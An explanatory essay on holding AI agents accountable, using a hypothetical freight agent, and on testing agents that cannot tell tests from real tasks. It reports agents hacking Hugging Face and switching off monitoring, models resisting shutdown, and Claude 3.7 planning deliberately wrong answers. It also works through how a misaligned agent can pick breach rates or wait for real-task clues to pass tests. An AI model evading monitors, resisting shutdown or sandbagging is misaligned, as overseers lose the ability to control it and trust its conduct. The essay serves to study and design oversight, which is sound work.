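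Cowen and Pearson call an agent untethered if no one can practically trace its actions to a person or institution that the law can hold accountable. Some people release such agents deliberately, and platforms already offer agents with no activity logs, no off switch and their own cryptocurrency. An agent may also keep running after its owner dies, belong to a shell company with no assets, or come from a country beyond the reach of the courts. These examples show that untethered agents are possible, but not how common they are.

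Arbel and colleagues also argue that holding humans liable is not enough, even when the operator is known and solvent. If a Walmart employee murders people, the law may hold the company liable for hiring or supervising him badly. But it also needs to punish the employee, who knows his own plans and can simply choose not to carry them out. An agent likewise makes many decisions that its operator never sees, and checking them all could cost more than the agent is worth.

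This is a good argument against relying on negligence alone, but it is weaker against strict liability, because a firm that cannot check every decision can still choose whether to let Porter handle payments. Punishing the agent as well helps only if the agent responds to the penalty.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal person, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, but AI agents would run it. Its human owners would have to disclose their names, and a change of ownership would take effect only after they recorded it publicly. The A-corp would act through a digital certificate, and no contract would bind it without that certificate. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant limited permissions to other agents.

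If Porter worked for an A-corp, customers could trace its bookings to the owners, who might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The A-corp would also pay damages from its own account. Even if every agent involved forgot the penalty, the A-corp would have less money for computing power. This could make up for some of what a stateless agent lacks, provided the manager's context includes the balance and the rule before acting.

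The penalty also has to reach the right agents. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for Betty, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, no punishment of Anna will deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied whenever either gets what she wants, courts have to punish both. To punish AI agents effectively, courts would need to know which copies share goals. Arbel and colleagues call this the problem of thick identity.

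Some evidence suggests that models can respond to whether other copies of them exist. In experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again.

An A-corp would remove the need to count agents in advance. Its managers would need its money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. An A-corp whose managers chose badly would waste its resources and go out of business. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like coherent agents that take care to avoid fines.

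This prediction is theoretical. It assumes that agents have goals that last beyond a single job, which a stateless agent may not have, and that courts catch enough breaches, since otherwise A-corps that cheat could outcompete honest ones. Arbel and colleagues invite sceptics to try an online simulation in which language models face changing legal incentives, but its penalties are simulated too. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would ban businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime.

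An A-corp could also recreate the judgment-proof problem. It separates the owner's other assets from the money the agents can lose, which is one of its attractions. But Porter's A-corp could not pay a fine of 100 if its owner had put in only 10. To prevent this, the law would have to require more capital or insurance, or let victims recover the rest from the owner.

### Capital and registration for agents without an owner

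An A-corp needs a human owner, so it cannot cover an agent that has none. Cowen and Pearson ask whether such an agent could hold capital itself, and call their essay an exploratory test rather than a recommendation. The law would first have to let agents own assets. An agent would then register, post capital, and use a cryptographic key to identify itself whenever it bought computing power, opened an account or signed a contract. A court could take some of that capital after a breach.

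Nobody can order an ownerless agent to register, so the proposal puts the duty on the firms that deal with it. A cloud provider or bank that served an unregistered agent might become liable for the agent's conduct. Cowen and Pearson borrow a comparison from Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who likens an unregistered agent to a "stateless vessel", which every law-abiding provider may refuse to serve. In maritime law, "stateless" means that a ship has no country's flag, so an agent that remembers everything could still be stateless in this sense.

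Capital could compensate victims even if the agent ignored every penalty, just as a court can seize and sell a ship whose owner is unknown. For penalties to deter the agent, it must also value money and keep the same identity between the breach and the penalty. Cowen and Pearson expect most untethered agents to value money because they need it for computing power. But a stateless agent might not know that an earlier fine had reduced its budget.

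They also identify an incidence problem, a gap between whatever makes a decision and whatever bears the consequences. An agent could act outside its registered identity, divide its business among several identities, or leak its key so that a signature no longer identifies anyone. On multiple identities, Arbel and colleagues reply that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers, because that would hinder its operations. Cowen and Pearson doubt that such a difficulty would restrain an untethered agent, which may have no internal organisation to disrupt.

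Cowen and Pearson think fining an agent is safer than shutting it down. A fined agent can keep operating within the system, so it still has a reason to obey the law. An agent that expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose by breaking the law, and repeated shutdowns would leave the agents that are best at evading them. This supports starting with fines and escalating from there, but only for agents that plan beyond their current session.

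James Broughel, in a reply to the essay, sees a tension at its centre because it places a requirement on agents for whom nobody is responsible. He accepts that the law can work through the firms these agents depend on. His example of how this can go wrong is Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department programme launched in 2013 that pressured banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. Broughel blames the choice of targets rather than the technique. He wants any such rule to operate openly, through law, against conduct that nobody defends.

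Broughel's main criticism is that an agent with private hardware, stolen credentials or cryptocurrency can avoid the firms that would check its registration, so the burden falls mostly on agents that were already willing to comply. Cowen and Pearson admit this. Broughel adds that banks' identity checks have the same weakness, and that a rule can still be useful if it improves behaviour in some cases. But he expects fully untethered agents to remain mostly out of reach. How serious this is depends on how long an agent can operate without buying anything from a law-abiding firm, and neither essay offers data on that.

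### What followed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The operator, OpenAI, was easy to identify and had substantial assets.

OpenAI responded to the attack with measures that do not require an agent to remember it, instead of trying to teach the agents a lesson. It moved to contain them on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). It also isolated its test environments more strictly, tightened network access and increased monitoring, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026).

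On 18 August the company said it had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. No court had penalised it by then. OpenAI may have acted partly because it expected penalties, in line with general deterrence, but it also had a reputation to protect and its own systems to secure.

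Despite these steps, another incident occurred during training on 20 September, and OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue OpenAI. He asked instead for $100 million in computing power and full records of what the agents had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

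Public authorities began by asking questions. In August, a coalition of 15 states called for more transparency (City & State PA, 2026). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In September, members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). That month, a private lawsuit asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI called the suit without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

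California issued its own subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

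The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Each would need to commit 20,000 violations for the total to reach the $100 million that Hugging Face's chief executive requested. A court might count violations differently, but the orders and the loss of profits could matter much more to OpenAI than these fines. As of 17 November 2026, no court had ruled on the state's claims.

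The complaint also suggests that outsiders may see few of an operator's breaches. SGGP, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public. If regulators learn about most breaches from the operator, the chance of detection in Becker's condition depends partly on the party they want to deter. Even an operator willing to report its breaches may miss some. The Associated Press reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

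## The case for testing agents that cannot tell a test from the real task

An agent that forgets is harder to punish but easier to test. If it remembers its tests, it can behave well until they are over. If it has no memory and the real task looks exactly like the tests, it can't know whether they are over. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, show how someone who can neither punish an agent nor limit its actions could use this uncertainty to catch bad agents and make those that pass the tests behave better.

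Their approach is an example of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested participants to the outcome the designer wants. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply mechanism design to AI agents more broadly, and suggest that designers could produce good behaviour by choosing what an agent learns about its own situation.

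### Nine tests and one real booking

Suppose Porter wants to steal from a customer. The marketplace gives it several fake bookings before a real one. All the bookings look the same, Porter doesn't remember earlier ones, and a theft in any test bars it from the real booking. If Porter could recognise the real booking, it would behave in every test, steal during the real one, and succeed every time.

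Since it can't, it has to steal with the same probability x in every booking. To succeed, it must behave in all k tests and then steal, which has a probability of

x × (1 − x)<sup>k</sup>.

This is largest when x = 1/(k + 1).

| Tests | Porter's best theft rate | Chance of passing every test | Chance of passing and then stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 38.7% | 3.9% |
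| 99 | 1% | 37.0% | 0.4% |

No other theft rate does better, so the last column is an upper limit even if Porter never works out its best strategy. After the first few tests, adding more hardly changes Porter's chance of passing and mainly makes Porter steal less often.

A ban after one breach is also hard on honest agents. An agent that makes a damaging mistake in 1% of its bookings has the same 37% chance of passing 99 tests as a Porter that steals in 1% of its bookings, so the marketplace could not use their results to tell them apart.

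### Screening and discipline

In Chen and colleagues' model, a principal (the person delegating the task) faces an agent that either shares her goals (aligned) or does not (misaligned). She knows only how likely each is. She gains G if the agent acts well in the real task and loses 1 if it acts badly. A misaligned agent gains R from acting badly and loses 1 from acting well. Both get nothing if she never deploys the agent. She chooses how many tests to run and which results lead to deployment. The agent knows these rules but not whether it is in a test, and it cares only about the real task.

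Tests can help the principal in two ways. Screening identifies misaligned agents before deployment, while discipline makes them act better, including after deployment. How much each contributes depends on how much a misaligned agent dislikes honest work. The table applies Chen and colleagues' formulas to an agent that gains 4 from a breach and a principal who runs nine tests and deploys the agent only if it passes them all.

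| What honest work in the real task is worth to the agent | Breach rate | Passes all nine tests | Passes and then breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 28% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 10% | 38.7% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

An agent that loses 1 by working honestly would rather not be deployed than behave well more than 80% of the time (R/(R + 1) in general). It therefore keeps breaching in tests, so enough tests will catch almost every such agent. Chen and colleagues focus on this case, which they treat as the worst kind of misalignment. An agent that gains 1 from honest work has more to lose by failing a test, and three tests are enough to make it behave every time.

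The principal can sometimes do better by being lenient. If G is 1, a misaligned agent that acts well 80% of the time is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to her on average. She could run many tests, set the pass mark just under 80%, and deploy every agent that passes. A misaligned agent would then behave just well enough to pass. If half of all agents are misaligned, she gains about 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 from deploying only the aligned ones. This leniency benefits her when R is greater than 1/G.

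However, testing works only if the principal can bind herself to the rule in advance. Once she believes that even misaligned agents are worth deploying, she has no reason to reject one that fails the test. An agent that expected this would stop behaving well. Without a binding commitment, she can gain no more than she would by deploying only aligned agents.

### What memory would change

A principal can also create uncertainty for an agent with a perfect memory by choosing the number of tests at random. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. In the model, a misaligned agent does best by breaching immediately, and it gets away with this only the one time in ten that there are no tests.

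But the principal then has to deploy one agent in ten without testing it. If she strongly suspects the agent is misaligned, she will want to break her own rule. The same difficulty arises with any random scheme that has a maximum number of tests, because an agent that can count knows when it has reached the last possible episode and breaches then. Chen and colleagues prove that without a binding commitment, such tests leave her no better off than deciding on her initial suspicion alone. If the agent forgets, she can still screen out misaligned agents by testing them, without making any promise.

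### The absent-minded driver and simulated players

Porter's problem resembles a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. An absent-minded driver has to turn off at the right junction but can't remember whether he has already passed one. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with three identical junctions. Turning off at the third is worth 10, driving past all three is worth 1, and turning off earlier is worth 0. A driver who always turns off gets 0, and one who never does gets 1. A driver who continues with a probability of about 74% at each junction gets 1.83 on average.

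Piccione and Rubinstein also showed that such a driver may want to change his plan when he reaches a junction, even though he has learned nothing unexpected. Whether he does depends on how he estimates where he is and how he compares his options. Chen and colleagues assume their agent sticks to the best plan.

The agent must also be unable to remember whether it has already made a decision. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) calls this absent-mindedness and distinguishes it from forgetfulness. If Porter's context showed that it had completed nine bookings, Porter might remember nothing about them and still know that the tests were over.

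When a marketplace runs a copy of Porter on a fake booking, it is simulating Porter to find out what Porter would do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another and then choose the best response. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), agents first watch a simulation of their own encounter, and the simulated agents may watch simulations too. Each agent therefore suspects that it is in a simulation, where defecting gains nothing and may stop the other agent from cooperating in reality. Mutual cooperation can then be stable if simulated agents care only about what happens in the real world.

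Simulation can partly replace a reputation record, since the marketplace observes how an agent acts now instead of looking up its past. It uses free copying and detachable memory, two of the features that Hu and colleagues say undermine reputation. But if the firm later replaces Porter's model, the test results will be weak evidence of how Porter will act, so the marketplace would still need something like Hu and colleagues' configuration binding.

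### What one clue can do

Suppose that some real bookings contain a clue that never appears in a test, such as a customer whose company Porter can look up. By stealing only when it sees the clue, Porter can pass any number of tests. If a fifth of real bookings contain the clue, Porter's chance of success against nine tests rises from 3.9% to 20%. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that the principal learns nothing from testing in such a case.

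Waiting for a clue that a task is real is less attractive to an agent that dislikes honest work, because it has to work honestly whenever no clue appears. In Chen and colleagues' model, an agent that gains 4 from a breach and loses 1 from honest work can defeat the tests this way only if at least a fifth of real tasks contain the clue.

Ambiguous clues do less damage. As long as every clue in the real task also appears in tests with some minimum frequency, running enough tests will still catch almost all agents that dislike honest work. Testers could therefore add realistic details to fake bookings without making each booking perfect.

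Some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. People designed this deception, but a language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### How often models recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from Anthropic's documentation. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share in which the model mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Spontaneous remarks can therefore seriously understate how often a model could recognise a test. However, asking afterwards may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't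 have while working. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these rates may be out of date.

Rates also vary widely between tests. Donnelly and colleagues measured how often Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, wrote in its reasoning that someone might be evaluating it. It did so in 29.5% of cases on one set of jailbreak prompts, which try to get round a model's safety training, but in only 0.5% on AgentHarm, which tests agents on harmful tasks. The rate was 9.5% on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. Some of those users may have been testing the model, but others probably were not. Such false alarms can help the principal, because an agent that mistakes a real task for a test has a reason to behave.

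Kovařík and colleagues cite an example of a model changing its behaviour because it suspected a test. According to the documentation in a test of biology knowledge, a high score would prevent deployment, and Claude 3.7 planned to give some wrong answers. It then wrote that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and submitted the correct answers. Those answers don't show what it would have done if it had not suspected a test.

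*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined whether the internal activity of six models differs between evaluation prompts and deployment prompts. In all six, a simple classifier could use that activity to tell the two apart, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models process the two kinds of prompt differently, but not that a model took any particular prompt for a test.

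Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict, for individual prompts, whether the sign would appear from the model's internal activity beforehand. None of the three families of methods could do this reliably, so testers can't yet confirm that an agent doesn't suspect it is being tested.

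A more promising approach is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking conversations from an earlier model's deployment, removing identifying details, and having a new model write the next reply. The new model's rate of evaluation awareness in these tests was much closer to its rate in actual use than its rate in traditional tests was. An agent like Porter would be harder to test this way because the marketplace would also have to simulate how carriers and payment systems respond to the agent's choices.

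### What the tester has to control

The principal in Chen and colleagues' model always knows whether an agent behaved well in a test. Kovařík and colleagues consider what happens if the agent can also do harm that the tester won't notice. A misaligned agent would then have no reason to comply fully. For example, Porter could choose a poor carrier in every test in exchange for a commission, as long as the choice looked reasonable. Chen and colleagues suspect that the most economically valuable tasks may also be the hardest to simulate and judge.

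A breach in a test must also be harmless, which the attack on Hugging Face was not.

A marketplace's biggest difficulty may be that it doesn't control Porter's memory. The firm could save a count of completed bookings, or tell Porter which customers are real. The method suits a developer testing its own model better, or a platform that runs the agents itself and can reset them.

The marketplace must also limit how often an operator can try again. If Porter stole half the time, it would pass nine tests only about once in 512 attempts, but with free names and copies the firm could keep trying until one passed. Chen and colleagues note that replacing a failed agent with a similar one could weaken discipline, but they leave this possibility out of their analysis.

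Finally, tests discipline an agent only if it adjusts its conduct to the odds of being tested. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests before 10,000 real uses. If a misaligned assistant inserted security flaws 1% of the time regardless of the tests, it would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing, but would then insert about 100 flaws in real use. An assistant that chose the best rate for its purposes, about 0.1%, would pass 37% of the time and then insert about ten.

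The best rate is easy to calculate when every test is identical. In more complicated cases, finding the best strategy can be very hard, and Tewolde and colleagues found that a popular commercial solver failed on all but tiny problems. An agent might still come close to the best strategy by trial and error during training, but it would take experiments to find out whether language models respond to expected losses at all.

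## Do language-model agents change their conduct when they are punished?

Several experiments have put language models into games where they can lose points for a breach. The results are hard to compare because the agents had different information about the penalty when they acted.

### Four situations

Suppose the marketplace suspends Porter for a week because it diverted a payment. Where the suspension is recorded determines what it can change afterwards.

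| Penalty | What Porter has when it next acts | Which proposals rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced in the context | The rule and the likely loss | The early steps of Johnson's ladder, a deposit the agent knows about, an A-corp's AI manager, and tests meant to discipline an agent |
| Suffered and still visible | The rule and Porter's own record | The rising penalties on Johnson's ladder |
| Suffered and then erased | Nothing about the penalty | None, although tests rely on the agent forgetting earlier tests |
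| Applied in training | Changed weights, but no record | None directly, although a developer that faces liability may retrain its model |

A ban that cuts off access, a fine on the operator and the harness of Hu and colleagues can all work even if the agent doesn't change its conduct. But Hu and colleagues' case for giving up punishment is weaker if announced penalties do change agents' conduct, because a marketplace can repeat an announcement in every session, even to an agent that doesn't remember earlier ones.

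### Penalties announced in advance

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, had ten language models post memes about news events on a simulated social network. Each round, an agent read an article and a discussion, then chose a meme and a community to post it in. Popular posts earned points called karma. Some memes were harmful, such as those that used slurs, mocked disabled people or presented invented claims as fact. In the instructions, the researchers warned agents that edgy or offensive memes had a 30% chance of removal and that a removal would reduce their karma.

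If b is a meme's basic popularity, a harmless meme in the right community earned 6b. A harmful one also earned 6b if it stayed up, but cost the agent 4b if the site removed it. On average it was worth

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b.

Harmful memes were slightly more popular to begin with, but in every event the best harmful meme was worth less karma than the best harmless one. An agent that had these figures and was trying to maximize karma would never have posted a harmful meme. The ten models did so in 26% to 79% of rounds, even under ordinary conditions. They had the chance of removal but not the karma values, so they may have treated offensive memes as worth more. The harmful category was also broad. Sakib and colleagues reviewed 380 of the harmful choices by hand and judged 152 genuinely harmful and 228 merely edgy.

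They also changed the stated chance of removal, which is p in Becker's deterrence condition. When they raised it from 30% to 50%, harmful choices rose from 30.3% to 36.4% under neutral instructions and from 40.4% to 42.6% under pressure to earn more, although a higher chance of removal should have made agents more careful. Both increases could be random variation, but the 95% intervals make a fall of more than about three percentage points unlikely. Lowering the stated chance to 20% made almost no difference under ordinary conditions, but under pressure harmful choices rose by 8 to 17 percentage points in the four models tested, so those agents took some account of the odds.

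The pressure came mainly from another announced penalty, elimination from the simulation for earning too little karma. In a comparison of three models on the same 33 events, adding this rule in calm language raised harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%. Threatening language without the rule had no clear effect. So these models did respond to a stated penalty, but the penalty was for low earnings, and they responded by taking more risks. A marketplace that banned freight agents for missing a sales target might encourage breaches in the same way. Cowen and Pearson's warning applies here too, since an agent that expects to be shut down has little more to lose.

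The pressure also affected what the agents reported. GPT-5.1 mentioned harm or risk in its reasoning every time it chose a harmful meme under ordinary conditions, but only 43% of the time under pressure. The measure is crude because it counts words from a fixed list. Still, a monitor that relies on an agent's own account could miss more breaches when the agent is under the most pressure.

Another experiment, reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), varied the size of a penalty. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. If all seven belong to the same group, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 of each token, so each copy ends up with more tokens by keeping them, even though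 the group does best when everyone contributes.

Before contributing, each agent chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Each punishment token reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3. The agents could read these rules and see their own last five rounds, including any punishment they had received.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
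|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

Deterrence may not explain why Llama's copies cooperated. They chose the group with sanctions, contributed almost everything and hardly ever punished anyone, but their average contribution stayed practically the same, at 18.8, when the experimenters cut a punished copy's loss from 3 tokens to 1. The models' explanations also suggest that punishment was a minor concern. Among models whose cooperation grew or held up over time, 91.5% of the explanations for contributions appealed to cooperation and 13.5% to avoiding punishment or retaliation, though such explanations may not reveal what caused a choice.

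o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed 6.1 instead of 5.4 after the weaker penalty. We can conclude little from this difference, because each variation had only one run and o1-mini's results varied widely between runs. In one explanation for contributing nothing, o1-mini noted that the group it had chosen had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation". It might have contributed more if it had been unable to avoid sanctions, but the experiment didn't test this because agents could always choose their group. An operator could similarly move its agent to a marketplace with looser rules.

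*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) also included threats of punishment but did not test whether they deter. Four agents shared a resource such as a fishery, and the experimenters gave one of them an uncooperative role. In a sample plan for the role of punisher, the agent warns that if anyone takes more than 8 units, it will take 40 units every round from then on. The plan specifies in advance which agent will break the limit in round 7, although the software can revise the plan during play.

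Without an uncooperative agent, four copies of GPT-4.1-mini never overfished and the fishery lasted all 12 rounds, so there were no breaches for a threat to prevent. Kulshreshtha and colleagues describe punishment as the most stable of the six uncooperative roles, but they report a survival rate of zero for GPT-4.1-mini across those roles. A punisher that overfishes forever after one breach can destroy the fishery it is meant to protect, which is one of the dangers graduated sanctions are designed to avoid.

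### Penalties the agent can still see

Sakib and colleagues found that, in a tournament between the ten meme-posting agents, agents chose harmful memes 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without one. They conclude that removal did not deter the agents.

Differences between the agents seem to explain only a small part of this gap. Qwen3-235B chose harmful memes in 22% of rounds and Gemma3-27B in 92%, and agents that post more harmful memes tend to have more of their posts removed. From the rates reported for each agent, we calculate that if all ten ignored removals, they would choose harmful memes about 50% of the time after a round with a removal and 45% of the time after a round without one.

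A better comparison would include only rounds that followed a harmful post. The simulation decided at random which of these posts to remove, so any later difference between agents whose posts were removed and agents whose posts stayed up would probably come from the penalty. The published comparison also counts rounds that followed a harmless post as clean, so it is weak evidence that removals made agents worse. It gives no sign that removals made them more careful.

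The agents also may not have known about the removals. The prompts printed in the paper show an agent's karma balance and its run of wins or losses, but contain no notice that the site removed a post. An agent might have seen its balance fall without knowing why.

The same doubt applies to a comparison that seems to show punishment backfiring. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had groups of four agents play a public goods game for ten rounds, with and without a stage in which one agent could punish another by spending 1 token to take 3 from it. The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

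| Players | Final contribution without punishment, out of 20 | Final contribution with punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.0 | 15.2 | About +12 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

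However, the printed prompts for the contribution decision contain only what each player contributed in earlier rounds and what the agent earned, with nothing about the punishment stage or any punishment received. If the agents saw nothing else, they chose their contributions without knowing that anyone could punish them, and the experiment could not show whether a known penalty deters.

The penalties also often fell on the wrong agents. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more received more punishment. An agent that worked this out from its earnings would have had a reason to contribute less. Only the largest model clearly aimed its punishment at low contributors. The software recorded unreadable punishment decisions as zero, so the true amount of punishment may have been higher.

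Teo has more useful evidence on how these models handle a visible history. When told what the other players would contribute, the largest model raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token they gave. Yet over ten rounds, average contributions rose slightly at every model size, whereas human contributions without punishment fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but telling it when it had reached the final round made almost no difference.

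Teo infers that these models respond to the general type of game but not to where they are in it. If the same were true of penalties, an agent on its last warning would behave like one with a clean record, which would be a serious problem for graduated sanctions. The finding may not extend to more capable models, since larger models did stop cooperating in the last round of a benchmark Teo cites.

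Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found better evidence that visible penalties can work. In the Cournot market they studied, fines with regular notices reduced collusion far more than a written ban did. The notices described each firm's own case, while the meme-posting agents had only a general warning about removal. This more specific information may explain why the fines had a clearer effect, although the advice in the notices may also have helped.

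### Penalties that leave the context

No experiment is needed to show that complete erasure removes a penalty's influence on the agent. A model's weights θ and its context c determine how likely it is to take each action a, which we can write as

π<sub>θ</sub>(a | c).

If the marketplace suspends Porter and then restarts it with the same weights and context, every action is exactly as likely as before. The penalty can't affect Porter's choice, though it could still affect the firm.

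An agent that does not remember being punished may still encounter traces of the punishment. A meme-posting agent that receives no notice of a removal may still see a lower balance. Porter might find that customers now require an extra approval, even if its context contains nothing about the suspension that led to the change. Such traces can change what an agent does without revealing which rule it broke.

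None of these four studies compares an agent's conduct before and after someone deletes the record of a penalty. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game comes closest, because each agent saw only its last five rounds, so a punishment in round 1 was no longer visible from round 7. But the agents also saw their own earlier explanations. If an agent wrote in round 6 that it should contribute more to avoid punishment, it could still read that explanation in round 7.

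An operator could deliberately delete the record of Porter's suspension but add an instruction to check every bank account before paying. Porter would then act on the lesson without knowing where it came from. Abba's operator did something close to this after the ban on Moltbook.

### Penalties that change the weights

A penalty can outlast the context if the developer applies it during training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and the developer scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

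Consider a simplified model that either behaves honestly, which scores 0, or commits a breach. The breach earns g, and with probability p the developer detects it and subtracts f. If the model currently breaches with probability x, the average change in the log-odds of a breach is proportional to

x × (1 − x) × (g − p × f).

Breaches therefore become rarer when p × f > g. This is Becker's condition again, but the model doesn't have to expect a penalty or care about it, because the training software adjusts the model's behaviour. The factor x × (1 − x) also means training has little effect on a breach the model almost never commits, since there are few examples to penalise.

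Suppose the model breaches half the time and the developer catches it three times. If each caught breach scores −1 and the learning rate is 1, the chance of another breach falls to 38%, then 25%, then 13%. Every later copy of these weights starts at 13%, even though none remembers a penalty, so training avoids both the memory problem and the copying problem. The pricing programs that Chica and colleagues studied learned from penalties in the same way.

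Teo compared versions of Qwen with and without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned versions contributed more in the first round, and this was the largest effect of any setting on opening contributions. Instruction tuning is not a punishment for free-riding, but the comparison suggests that training can have lasting effects on how a model behaves, even before it has any experience of a particular game.

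Because a developer can penalise only the breaches it detects, training can also teach a model to conceal them.

Training is also hard to use as a sanction. The marketplace can suspend Porter but normally can't change its weights, and the firm may be renting the model from a developer that serves thousands of other customers. The developer would have to decide whether one diverted payment justified changing the model for all of them. If the weights are public, copies already downloaded would stay the same, and an operator could go back to one.

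### From points to real work

In these games, the gain from a breach and the penalty for it are in the same units, so an agent only has to compare two amounts of karma or tokens. Porter is instructed to book freight, and a week's suspension has no obvious value in such units. The points may also have mattered to the agents only because of their instructions. The firms in the Cournot market were told to maximise profit, and the meme-posting agents were told to increase their karma. A marketplace might get a stronger response by explaining how a penalty would interfere with the agent's task, for example that a diverted payment would cancel the booking. None of the four studies tested this.

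A deployed agent's penalty also usually falls on its operator. Sakib and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by having three models advise a client instead of investing for themselves. Harmful choices rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Most of the increase came from Gemini 3 Flash, whose rate rose from 27.3% to 48.5%, while the other two models' rates rose by about three points each. These results are too uneven to show that agents give less weight to other people's losses, but they don't support the hope that an agent will be more careful with its operator's money.

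Games may also make models look either worse or better than they are. A model might post an offensive meme in a simulation more readily than it would steal from a real customer, but a model that recognizes signs of a test may behave better than it would at work. The models are also no longer new. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested their models in early 2025, and the Qwen 2.5 models are from 2024. Results from models that worked through the games less carefully may not apply to agents that can calculate expected losses accurately.

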